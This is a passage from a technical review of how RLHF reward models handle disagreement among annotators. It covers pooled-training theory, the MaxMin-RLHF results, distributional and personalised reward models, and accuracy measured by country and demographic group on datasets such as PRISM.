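Response $a$ has the highest average value and beats both $b$ and $c$ by 60% to 40%. But $b$ beats $c$ by 90% to 10%, so $b$ wins an average of 65% of its comparisons, while $a$ wins 60%. The reward model therefore scores $b$ highest.

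This also lowers accuracy. Ranking $a$ first, then $b$, then $c$ would match 60%, 90% and 60% of the choices on the three pairs. The average is 70%, the highest any single ranking can reach. The trained model ranks $b$ above $a$ and matches only 63.3%. Even with unlimited labels, pooled training can therefore produce a less accurate model than the best single score.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, a score that can take any value for each response, and equally frequent comparisons between all pairs of responses. Real datasets often compare only two responses per prompt, in which case the Borda count is the same as a majority vote.

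Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the ranking matches average value if people's valuations vary around each response's average independently and in the same way for every response, under mild conditions on the distribution. This amounts roughly to treating disagreement as random error. The match can fail when some responses divide people much more than others.

For instance, a chatbot for American college applicants might learn mostly from high-income students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is for low-income students. It would learn to leave the grant out, although the few students who need the information would gain far more from seeing it than the others would lose.

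No method can always tell from choices alone which of two responses people value more on average. Suppose half of all people value the second response 3 points more than the first, and the other half value it 1 point less. The second response is then better by 1 point on average. If the first half instead value it 1 point more and the other half 3 points less, it is worse by 1 point on average. The vote is 50:50 in both cases.

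### The impossibility result and its experiment

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, study how far a pooled model ends up from each group. For two groups, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that members of each choose the first response, and let $\eta$ be the first group's share of the labels. The pooled probability is $p = \eta p_1 + (1-\eta)p_2$, so

$$|p - p_1| = (1-\eta)\,|p_1-p_2|.$$

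In the opening example, the pooled probability for a conflicting pair is 70%, which is 30 points from group A's 100% and 70 points from group B's 0%. When two groups conflict in this way, the pooled probability is always further from the smaller group's.

Chakraborty and colleagues use this distance to derive a lower bound on the difference between the parameters of the pooled reward model and those of a model for one group. From that they derive a lower bound on the reward the group loses when developers train a language model on the pooled scores. Both bounds grow as the group's share of the labels shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive. The published bound on lost reward is too large because it omits a square that its proof requires, but the corrected bound is still above zero.

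The result assumes unlimited data, Bradley–Terry preferences and a score that is a weighted sum of fixed features. It also assumes that the pooled model can reproduce the averaged probabilities, which is not always possible. In the three-response example, $a$ beats $b$ 60% of the time and $b$ beats $c$ 90% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula would then require $a$ to beat $c$ 93% of the time, but $a$ beats $c$ only 60% of the time.

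"Impossibility" here means that no single set of parameters is best for every group. The theorem does not determine the model's accuracy for the minority, because different parameters can still produce the same choices.

To measure accuracy, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate annotators from two groups. One group wanted answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. The researchers varied the ratio of the groups in the training data. The last column is calculated from their results, with each group weighted by its share of the training data.

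| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Both groups equal | Weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% | 68.9% |

Minority accuracy fell by 28 points between the first row and the last, to well below chance, while the average weighted by group size hardly changed. Most of the fall occurred by 2:1, so accuracy can be low even for a group that isn't tiny. But the annotators were simulated and given deliberately opposed instructions, so they probably disagree more sharply and consistently than most real groups. Measuring accuracy by country and demographic group requires real annotators.

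### Predicting a distribution of scores

One response to disagreement is to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. In one version of Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, the model gives response $a$ a mean $\mu_a$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_a$. When annotators choose $a$ over $b$, the loss is

$$-\ln\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right).$$

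A second version predicts a probability for each of ten fixed score levels. In both versions, a wide distribution is a sign that the response's value depends on something missing from the model's input.

The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, which combines choices about helpfulness with choices about avoiding harm. The prompts often revealed which standard applied, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite standard. They then tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to make an AI system give harmful answers.

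| Model trained on both kinds of choice | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, compared by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same model, compared by 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten levels, compared by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same model, compared by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from using a pessimistic estimate, which penalises responses that are good by one standard and bad by another. Predicting a distribution did not help by itself, since comparing the means gave worse results on jailbreaks than a single score. The pessimistic estimate was about 2 points less accurate on helpfulness than the single-score model, and it could also penalise an unusual response that a minority values highly.

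Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested a similar method on real disagreement. With the original loss, the model's accuracy was only 53.3% on MultiPref and 57.4% on HelpSteer2. They changed the loss to use ties and the strength of each preference, and to account for people's tendency to rate similar responses alike. This raised accuracy to 66.4% and 68.4%, within 0.1 points of an ordinary reward model trained on majority labels. Predicting a distribution was unlikely to raise accuracy much above the ordinary model's, because the model still has to choose one response for everyone.

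The method's benefit was in recognising contested pairs. It rated a random contested pair as more contested than a random agreed one 61.5% of the time on MultiPref and 58.2% on HelpSteer2, compared with 45.8% and 48.2% for the ordinary model. Guessing would give 50%. A version that predicts the five possible ratings reached 64.8% on HelpSteer2, but its accuracy was 2.4 points lower than the ordinary model's. Developers could use such estimates to choose pairs for more labelling, but at this level of performance they would miss many contested ones.

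A wide distribution can still mean either that two groups disagree about a response or that every annotator is unsure about it. Telling these cases apart requires repeated choices from identifiable annotators.

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, keep a single score but try to make its gaps reflect how many people agree. They asked Llama-3 70B to judge each training pair ten times. If $k$ of the ten judgements favour the first response, the margin is $m = |k-5|/5$, which is 1 when the judgements are unanimous and 0 when they split evenly. The new loss,

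$$-\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})-m\big),$$

pushes scores further apart on pairs with a larger margin.

For 150 test pairs, three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. On prompts with several good answers, the correlation between these estimates and the model's predictions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On prompts with a single correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. The gain is small, and the test compares the model's predictions with guesses about other people's preferences instead of actual votes. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that ten answers from one language model may not vary in the same way as answers from ten people.

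### Maximising the worst-off group's reward

Chakraborty and colleagues instead keep a separate reward model for each group and train the language model to raise the lowest of the groups' rewards. The developer doesn't need to know the groups in advance. The method assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on its assigned annotators, and repeats. In the simulated data, every annotator was in the right group after four rounds. The developer must still set the number of groups and needs several choices from each annotator.

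The table shows their published win rates against the original language model, averaged over three pairs of opposed groups. GPT-4 judged the responses by each group's preferences.

| Training method | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, groups 1:1 | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| One reward model, groups 10:1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| Raising the lowest group's reward | 56.6% | 57.2% |

The second group, the minority at 10:1, gained almost 12 points compared with that row, and the first group lost nothing. Each published win rate comes from only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little, but the second group did better in all three pairs.

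Both groups can gain because a language model can write a new response that suits them both. In a smaller experiment with film reviews, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive text and 20% wanted short text. Training on one pooled reward model produced positive but long reviews, while the new method produced short, positive ones.

Where no such compromise exists, protecting the worst-off group lowers accuracy for other groups. In the opening example, protecting B would mean siding with A on only half of the conflicting pairs. B's accuracy would rise by 20 points, A's would fall by 20, and the average over labels would drop from 88% to 80%. Protecting a very small group, or one that the clustering created from noisy labels, could lower everyone else's accuracy in the same way.

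The method also requires comparing scores from different reward models to find the worst-off group. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so adding a constant to one group's scores could change which group appears to have the lowest reward. Developers would first need to put the groups' scores on a common scale, which pairwise choices do not provide.

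## Measured accuracy by country and demographic group

To measure how well a reward model predicts one group's choices, researchers need preference pairs that record who made each choice. Many datasets don't include this information. HH-RLHF, for example, does not link its choices to its 115 annotators. CARB, the cultural benchmark in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, can't measure this either, because its labels record whether a response fits a culture and is factually correct, not which response people from that culture would choose.

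### Two datasets that record who chose

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each participant filled in a survey about their background and values, then held about six conversations with AI systems, some on any topic and some on their values or a controversial subject. Up to four systems answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100 on a slider. In later turns, the participant rated two answers from the system they had liked best. A preference pair is any two of these answers with different scores.

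Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, introduced a larger dataset, Community Alignment, from only five countries.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 (by birth) | United States, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
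| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

The last row, Community Alignment, is the most useful for comparing groups because many people judged the same responses. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so accuracy could differ between two countries because one country's response pairs were harder.

PRISM also has few participants per country outside the United Kingdom and the United States. Kirk and colleagues aimed for at least 300 people from each of those two, which leaves at most about 900 for all other countries, or roughly 12 per country. At 19 comparisons each, 12 people supply about 230 comparisons, far fewer than the roughly 1,100 per group needed to detect a five-point gap.

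### Who is missing

Everyone in PRISM speaks English and does paid online tasks, and the sample skews White, Western and educated. Community Alignment includes native speakers of French, Italian and Portuguese, but the instructions were in English and the company that supplied the annotators screened for some knowledge of English. Community Alignment has no annotators from Africa, East Asia or the Middle East.

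Few annotators in the five countries were older or less educated. Those over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. In India, 74% of annotators were under 35, 4% were 55 or over, and 69% were men. In the United States, only 8% had no education beyond secondary school. Zhang, Milli and colleagues recruited a second round of annotators and selected subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, totaling 2,215 people, but could not balance them by education.

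Some preferences are missing from the data because none of the available responses reflected them. If all four answers to a question about grief are secular, nobody can choose a religious one. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested 21 language models on everyday requests and found that in 60 to 80% of sets of four answers from the same model, no answer expressed traditional values, or none put security first.

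They also relabelled PRISM's first-turn responses according to one set of values at a time and trained language models on the relabelled data. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO expressed the target values more strongly than the original model in only 53 to 63% of comparisons. When they replaced the responses with sets written to differ in values, the share rose to between 70 and 96%. Accuracy figures from PRISM may therefore understate how much groups disagree.

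### How much countries differ

Zhang, Milli and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, each with four short responses. One was the ordinary answer from Llama 3.3 70B, and the other three expressed opposing or balanced values. Among the other three responses, people's choices between secular and traditional values, and between self-expression and security, were distributed similarly in all five countries. Most of the variation was within countries.

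People in the United States chose Llama's ordinary answer 61% of the time, compared with 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. A reward model that always scored that answer highest would have picked Americans' favourite response 61% of the time and Indians' 35% of the time. Careless answering could explain part of the gap, since people choosing at random would pick the ordinary answer 25% of the time. Translation could also explain part of it, because most participants outside the United States read translated text.

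### Pair accuracy in seven countries

In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) measured pair accuracy on PRISM by country. They left out the United Kingdom and the United States because they took them to represent majority opinion, and kept seven other countries with more than 20 participants. For each country, they set aside 15% of participants for testing and trained on the others' choices.

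The researchers started from two general reward models, both classifiers: a small one from the OpenAssistant project and the larger Tülu 3 8B. They tested each model unchanged, then trained a separate copy on each country's choices. The table gives accuracy in percent. Its numbers of test pairs are inferred from the published percentages, because the actual counts were not published.

| Country | Test pairs | OpenAssistant, general | OpenAssistant, country-trained | Tülu, general | Tülu, country-trained |
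|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 462 | 54.5 | 60.0 | 63.6 | 63.6 |
| South Africa | 281 | 64.1 | 61.8 | 63.4 | 61.5 |
| New Zealand | 359 | 56.6 | 62.6 | 61.6 | 65.7 |
| Australia | 411 | 59.6 | 59.9 | 66.2 | 65.0 |
| Mexico | 122 | 51.6 | 60.9 | 51.6 | 52.2 |
| Israel | 284 | 63.0 | 66.0 | 62.7 | 62.5 |
| Canada | 346 | 60.4 | 63.6 | 68.8 | 69.6 |
| Average | | 58.6 | 62.1 | 62.6 | 62.9 |

The general OpenAssistant model's accuracy ranges from 51.6% on Mexican choices, hardly better than guessing, to 64.1% on South African ones. Tülu also scores 51.6% for Mexico, but it is most accurate for Canada.

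The evidence that accuracy differs between countries is weak. Mexico has 122 pairs, so its 95% interval extends about 9 points either way. A chi-squared test of whether all seven accuracies are equal gives 12.56 for the OpenAssistant model, just below the 5% threshold of 12.59, and 13.50 for Tülu, which is above it. The test treats every pair as independent, but the Mexican pairs probably come from about six people, or fewer if one opening message supplied several pairs. A few participants with unusual tastes or hard questions could have produced the low Mexican score.

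Kirk and colleagues found similar instability when they ranked the 21 AI systems in PRISM by participants' ratings. Compared with the overall ranking, Mistral 7B was seven places higher among participants born in Africa, and Llama 7B was seven places lower among those born in Asia. But the order of the leading systems also changed a lot between random samples of 100 people.

Low accuracy in every country may partly come from how the pairs were made. Oh and colleagues turned slider scores into choices, and in one of their published examples, a Chilean participant scored two answers 94 and 93. The same person might well reverse that choice on another day. Kirk and colleagues treated gaps of up to five points as ties when they ranked the systems. Such near-ties reduce the highest accuracy any model can reach.

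### What training on a country's choices changes

Training on each country's choices raised the OpenAssistant model's average by 3.6 points. The model may have learned national preferences, or training on anyone's choices from PRISM might help a small model judge the kind of text PRISM contains. Its answers are short, because the systems had instructions to stay within 50 words, and many of the topics are controversial. Oh and colleagues do not report how a model trained on one country's choices does on another country's, which would separate the two explanations. The results for Tülu fit the second explanation better, since the same training raised that model's average by only 0.3 points.

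Oh and colleagues also tested the country-trained models on just the pairs where the general model had disagreed with the country's annotators. They call these pairs "true country-specific" preferences but warn against reading them as authentic cultural values. The general model scores 0% on these pairs by definition, and the country-trained models matched the annotators on only 27.4% of them.

That figure is easier to interpret alongside the pairs the general model got right. If the general model disagrees with a country on a share $d$ of the pairs, and a trained model is right on a share $a_d$ of those and $a_s$ of the others, then

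$$A = (1-d)\,a_s + d\,a_d.$$

Relative to the general model, training adds $d\,a_d$ to accuracy and subtracts $(1-d)(1-a_s)$. The last two columns below are calculated from the OpenAssistant model's published accuracies, averaged over the seven countries.

| Training | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where the general model disagreed | Points gained | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (general model) | 58.6% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
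| All of the country's choices | 62.1% | 27.4% | 11.4 | 7.9 |
| Only choices the general model got wrong | 46.9% | 63.0% | 26.1 | 37.8 |
| All choices, strong disagreements weighted less | 61.1% | 18.2% | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% | 12.0 | 7.2 |

Ordinary training corrected errors worth 11.4 points of accuracy and introduced new ones worth 7.9 points. When the model was trained only on choices the general model had gotten wrong, its accuracy on such pairs more than doubled, but its accuracy on the other pairs fell so far that overall accuracy dropped below chance.

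This is probably because every training pair in the third row contradicts the general model, so the easiest way to fit them is to reverse that model's choices. A model that reversed every choice would score 100% on the disagreements and about 41% overall. With Tülu, full reversal would give 37.5% overall, and the model trained this way scored 39.1%. A high score on the disagreement pairs therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned a country's preferences.

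The disagreements are also not all cultural. In one example, a Canadian participant asked how to start learning Japanese at an older age. One response was encouraging, while the other began "I am 58 and have always wanted to learn a new language", as though the user were still talking. The participant rated the encouraging answer higher, 31 to 11, but the general model scored it −1.5 and the other 4.75. Most people in any country would probably agree with the participant, so a pair like this counts as a distinctively Canadian preference only because the general model made a mistake.

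### Filtering and weighting

Oh and colleagues' own method, SCPO, uses the general model's scores to decide which training pairs to keep and how much each one counts.

The filter keeps a pair if the general model gives the country's choice a Bradley–Terry probability below a threshold $\tau$. At $\tau = 0.5$, only disagreements remain. The tuned version uses $\tau = 0.7$, which also keeps pairs where the general model agreed without much confidence, about 58% of the data. Each pair that remains then gets the weight

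$$W = \min\Big(e^{\,(r_g(x,y^{+}) - r_g(x,y^{-}))/\beta},\; 1\Big),$$

where $r_g$ is the general model's score, $y^{+}$ the response the annotator preferred, and $\beta$ a constant that sets how fast the weight falls. Training multiplies the usual loss for the pair by $W$. A pair on which the general model agrees with the annotator has full weight. With $\beta = 1$, a disagreement of one point has a weight of 0.37, and one of three points has a weight of 0.05.

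The tuned method averaged 63.4% accuracy, 1.3 points more than training on all of a country's choices. It was better in five countries and slightly worse in Chile and New Zealand. The choice of pairs seems to matter, since in a separate comparison the filtered subsets reached 63.7% and random subsets of the same size and weighting reached 60.3%.

There are two reasons to discount the gain. Oh and colleagues describe no separate validation data, and the comparisons that favour the tuned settings use the test pairs, so some of the improvement may come from picking settings that happened to suit those pairs. The method also did not carry over to the stronger model, Tülu, where the tuned version averaged 61.8%, below the untrained general model. Weighting without filtering did best there, at 63.0%.

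A more basic objection is that the weighting may remove real minority views. Oh and colleagues argue that a small disagreement often reflects a subtle cultural difference, while a choice that contradicts a confident general model is more likely to be a mistake. They also want to keep a country's model from absorbing extreme preferences. But a group with firmly different values would also contradict the general model when it is confident, and the method gives those pairs the least weight in training.

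PRISM records how strongly each person preferred a response, but the weights don't reflect this, as the paper's own examples show. Another Canadian participant asked whether Nietzsche was wrong and scored two answers 92 and 52. The general model preferred the second answer by 1.4 points, so the participant's clear preference got a weight of 0.25. The Chilean participant's choice between answers scored 94 and 93 got a weight of 0.5. Using the slider scores as well would help distinguish conviction from noise.

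The results give the objection some support. Weighting alone cut accuracy on the disagreement pairs from 27.4% to 18.2% and overall accuracy by a point. New Zealand's best result, 63.2%, came with $\beta = 4$, the setting that reduces the weights least. Oh and colleagues themselves suggest that stronger weighting may remove useful information there. But with so few people per country, the best setting for any one country could easily be due to chance.

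### Comparing scores with survey answers

Surveys cover far more people than preference datasets do, so some researchers compare reward model scores with survey answers. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) did this for seven open reward models, including the small OpenAssistant model that Oh and colleagues later used. The main test used 493 questions from American opinion surveys, with answers broken down into 60 groups by traits such as age, income, religion and party.

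For each question $q$, the reward model scored every possible answer $c$, and Yang turned the scores into shares:

$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}.$$

A group's alignment with the model is 1 minus the distance between these shares and the group's actual answers, scaled so that 0 is the worst possible match and 1 is a perfect match.

Alignment differs from pair accuracy, and the two can rank models in opposite orders. If 60% of a group answers yes to a question and 40% answers no, a model that scores both answers equally predicts a 50:50 split. Its alignment is 0.90, but it matches only half of the group's choices. A model that predicts 90:10 has an alignment of 0.70 but matches 60% of the choices, the most that any single ranking can match. Doubling all of a model's scores would also change its alignment without changing which answers it prefers.

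Yang found that alignment between reward models and demographic groups depended more on the model than on the group. Alignment with all PRISM participants ranged from 0.732 for one model to 0.930 for another. The order of the groups varied less between models. In the survey data, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67 over all groups, but it was 0.91 for income groups, 0.83 for political parties and only 0.30 for ethnic groups. The models were most aligned with people from the American South and people with less formal education, and less aligned with some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

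The stable order could reflect a shared bias, perhaps from similar training data. It could also arise if most of the models give fairly even shares, because they would then all look closest to the most evenly divided groups. In either case, the order does not measure how often a reward model would pick the chatbot response that a member of the group prefers. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and Yang planned to repeat the study with newer ones.

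Yang tried three ways of describing a group before the question to tell the reward model whose views to reflect. Most models matched the group's views better without any description.

Another test in the same study measures accuracy, using questions that are designed to reveal stereotypes and have a correct answer. All the models did worse on questions about disabled people than about some other groups, such as women. But these results are grouped by who the question is about, so they don't show whose preferences the models predict.

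Oh and colleagues also compared the OpenAssistant model's scores with national survey answers. Their method raised the average match across Chile, Australia, Mexico and Canada from 83.0% to 89.7%, although the match in Australia fell slightly. They chose these countries because the method had already done best there on PRISM.

### Comparing average scores

In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models give different groups the same average score. Their "demographic groups" are researchers in eight academic fields, including physics, economics and computer science. For each field, they took 2,000 papers, turned each title into a request for an abstract, and had eight reward models score the paper's real abstract as the response.

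For every model, average scores differed significantly in at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields. Five of the seven other models ranked the fields much as Nemotron-4-340B did, with correlations above 0.8. If abstracts in all eight fields are equally good, as Song and colleagues assume, these results are evidence that scores shift between fields. The test cannot measure accuracy, because each prompt has only one response.

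Song and colleagues also conclude that the best reward models are the fairest. They base this on the largest difference between two fields, divided by the model's average score, which was 12% for Nemotron and 263% for a Tülu model. But reward scores have no fixed zero point, so these percentages mean little. Nemotron had the second-largest differences of the eight models by the F-statistic, which compares the differences between fields with the spread within them and does not depend on the zero point.

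*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) compares a reward model's scores for an identical response after changing only the race or gender mentioned in the prompt. Scores were about 0.24 points higher for prompts that mentioned a white person or a man. According to the study, this constant difference has no effect in GRPO, which compares responses to the same prompt. The reward model also scored responses higher when they were tailored to the version of the prompt being scored. This does affect comparisons within a prompt, so training would encourage a language model to answer the two versions differently.

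### Age, gender and education

Evidence on other demographic groups comes mostly from language models that label text, not from reward models judging preference pairs. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) found that language models' judgements of social norms were closest to those of people under 40 and people with high incomes. Yang found reward models relatively close to people earning under $30,000, so the direction of the income gap seems to depend on the models and the measure. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compared LLM judges with the full range of labels from each group and found biases whether or not the prompt described the group.

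*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) measures how often language models give the same label as individual annotators, by gender, race and education, which is the nearest measure to pair accuracy. Within one dataset, different models mostly favoured the same groups, but those groups differed between datasets. By far the strongest predictor of agreement between models and annotators was how much the annotators disagreed with each other about the item.

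## Accuracy for individual annotators

Accuracy for a demographic group is itself an average, so it can hide a member whose choices the reward model usually gets wrong.

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case in a dataset of eight simulated users. Majority-vote labels matched one user's choices 93% of the time and another's only 33% of the time. A pooled reward model failed to capture the second user's preferences, but a model trained only on that user's choices captured them.

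### Whether demographic attributes predict individual ratings

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) examines how 1,394 PRISM participants use the 100-point rating scale. Each person has an offset, which is how generously they rate, and a slope, which is how many rating points they add when a reward model's score rises by one. Raj tested both against age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency. After a correction for multiple tests, only gender was reliably related to the offset, and it explained 1.8% of the variance. No attribute was reliably related to the slope.

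This result is about how people use the rating scale, so the test doesn't rule out demographic differences in what they choose. Two people with the same offset can disagree on every pair, while someone whose ratings are 20 points higher than another person's can still prefer the same response in each one.

Other studies predict the ratings themselves and also find that demographics help little. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3 8B to predict how individuals rate texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. Giving the model an annotator's age, gender, race and education improved predictions slightly, and giving it an annotator ID improved them much more. For annotators not in the training data, the demographic details made almost no difference. The slight improvement from demographics came mainly from people with a unique combination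 of attributes, which the model could use as an ID.

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra et al., 2025) found that a person's past ratings best predicted their other ratings. The second-best predictor was a short description of the person's values, which a language model wrote from those ratings and which kept over 70% of the useful information. Demographics usually added little, except on a survey of American opinions, where political affiliation was highly predictive. The results for PRISM were too noisy for firm conclusions.

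Groups can still be useful if researchers form them from people's ratings. On the opinion survey and a set of toxicity ratings, sorting people with similar values into eight clusters predicted their answers about as well as writing a separate description for each person.

### Adjusting for each person's use of the scale

PEBS stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. It starts from a reward model trained on everyone's choices and converts its scores into predicted ratings for each person. For rater $j$ and response $i$, the predicted rating is

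$$\hat{s}_{ji} = \alpha_j r_i + \beta_j,$$

where $r_i$ is the reward model's score, $\alpha_j$ the slope and $\beta_j$ the offset. The method first fits this line to the rater's own past ratings. With only a few ratings, the fit is unreliable, so PEBS then draws the slope and the offset separately towards the population mean. For the offset,

$$\tilde{\beta}_j = \omega_j \hat{\beta}_j + (1-\omega_j)\,\beta_{\text{pop}}, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}.$$

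Here $\tau^2$ is how much true offsets vary between people, and $V_j$ is the uncertainty in person $j$'s estimate. As a person supplies more ratings, the weight $\omega_j$ approaches 1 and the estimate depends almost entirely on their own data.

On PRISM, Raj estimates $\tau^2$ at 115.7 for offsets and 26.2 for slopes, and the standard deviation of leftover noise at 23.5. For a rater with five ratings, $V_j$ for the offset is $23.5^2/5 \approx 110$, so $\omega_j$ is 0.51. If the reward scores of the five responses have a variance of 1, the slope has the same $V_j$ but a weight of 0.19. The table applies these weights to an invented rater, with reward scores measured from the rater's average.

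| | Population | Rater's own fit | PEBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Slope | 8 | 13 | 9 |
| Predicted rating, reward score +1 | 68 | 93 | 79 |
| Predicted rating, reward score −1 | 52 | 67 | 61 |

With 20 ratings instead of five, the weight for the offset would rise to 0.81 and the estimate to about 76.

Using the population's line for every rater gave a root mean squared error of 25.5 points on held-out PRISM ratings. Fitting each rater separately reduced the error to 23.7, and PEBS reduced it to 23.3, which is 8.6% lower than the error with the population's line. When Raj held out whole conversations, a harder test, PEBS reduced the error by 5.9%.

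Most of the gain comes from knowing how generous each rater is. Adjusting only the offset reduced the error by 7.5%, and this part of the gain appears even when the reward model's scores are shuffled. PEBS made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. It predicted better than the population line once a rater had supplied about five ratings, but worse with around three.

### Why pair accuracy stays the same

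PEBS left pair accuracy unchanged at 68.34%. If a rater's slope is positive, the predicted ratings keep the order of the reward scores, so accuracy cannot change. Similarly, pair accuracy cannot be used to detect score shifts between languages.

PEBS predicts ratings better, but it would appear useless if judged by accuracy alone. It ranks any two responses the same way for everyone with a positive slope, so it cannot help a system choose the response that a particular person prefers. When two groups prefer different responses, PEBS is still wrong for one of them. Developers therefore need to decide whether they want to predict ratings or choices before they pick a measure.

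Two of Raj's other results are harder to explain. The average Bradley–Terry loss fell by 5.7%, which Raj attributes to raters with unusual offsets. But a rater's offset cancels out of that loss, so the improvement should come from the slopes. Raj also used the adjusted scores to relabel preference pairs and trained new models on them, which raised accuracy by 8.8 points for one model and 12.9 for another. When the same rater scored both responses in a pair, the original scores would have given nearly the same labels, so the gain probably comes from the relabelling rather than the adjustment.

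### Learning preferences from a few choices

Separate reward models for each user could rank the same responses differently, but training each one takes many choices from that user. Most personalised reward models instead share parameters across users, with only a few numbers estimated for each person.

One method, LoRe, learns several base scores that all users share and gives each user $u$ a set of weights:

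$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{uk} R_k(x,y).$$

Suppose one base score rewards detail and the other rewards brevity. A long response gets 3 for detail and 0 for brevity, and a short one gets 1 and 2. For a user who weights detail at 0.8 and brevity at 0.2, the personal scores are 2.4 for the long response and 1.2 for the short one. For a user with the weights reversed, they are 0.6 and 1.8, so the short response ranks higher.

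PAL similarly describes each person as a mixture of shared prototypes. Variational preference learning (VPL) infers a list of numbers, called a latent variable, from a person's past choices and uses it to score new responses. *P-GenRM* (2026) combines user prototypes with a generative reward model. According to Raj, its error in predicting PRISM ratings is 8.1% lower than that of PEBS when whole conversations are held out.

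### Results with real annotators

Personalised reward models often do well with simulated users, who can disagree sharply with each other but never contradict themselves. Results with real people are weaker. Dong and colleagues compared several methods on summaries, using the five annotators who had labelled the most. All but one of the methods, including ordinary pooled training, had similar accuracy. Personalisation could add little because majority-vote labels already matched each annotator on 81 to 87% of pairs.

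*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested personalised models on people who were not in the training data. The models learned each person's preferences from some of their choices, and the table shows accuracy on the rest. The summary data have simple two-way preferences about style, and Pref-LaMP is the study's own dataset.

| Reward model | Summaries | PRISM | Pref-LaMP |
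|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 73.7% | 64.5% | 85.0% |
| LoRe | 82.6% | 56.5% | 65.6% |
| PAL | 87.0% | 62.5% | 53.8% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 62.7% | 51.5% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.3% | 43.6% |

LoRe and PAL clearly beat the pooled model on the summaries, but no personalised model did so on PRISM. The new PRISM users averaged only 14.5 choices each, for both learning and testing. The reward models were also small, with at most 0.5 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better.

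Some earlier good results on PRISM were not based on its participants' real choices. Rezk and colleagues report that PReF used GPT-4o-mini to simulate 50 users for each pair of responses, because real PRISM participants did not judge the same responses. The code released for LoRe does not reproduce its published PRISM results.

In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 participants from PRISM talked to four language models two years after the original study, without knowing which was which. One was a generic Llama model, one received a description of the participant in its prompt, one had been trained with DPO on everyone's PRISM choices, and one had also learned a representation of each individual. Participants preferred both models trained on PRISM to the other two, but learning individual preferences was only marginally better than training on everyone's choices together.

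### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 preference pairs built from questions people posted online. Each question comes with the person's earlier posts and a list of points they wanted an answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the chosen response to cover those points and the rejected one to avoid them.

Gemini 3 Flash was also the most accurate judge, with 72.4% on arts and entertainment, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society and culture. The models did not see each person's earlier posts, so these scores measure how often a model's general judgement matches a person's wishes, not how well it uses information about that person.

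Giving Gemini the list of points raised its accuracy to between 97.8% and 99.1%, so the difficulty is working out what the person wants. Adding the earlier posts directly to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. Ma and colleagues then trained a separate model to predict the list from the posts, which restored the lost accuracy and often improved on the original result.

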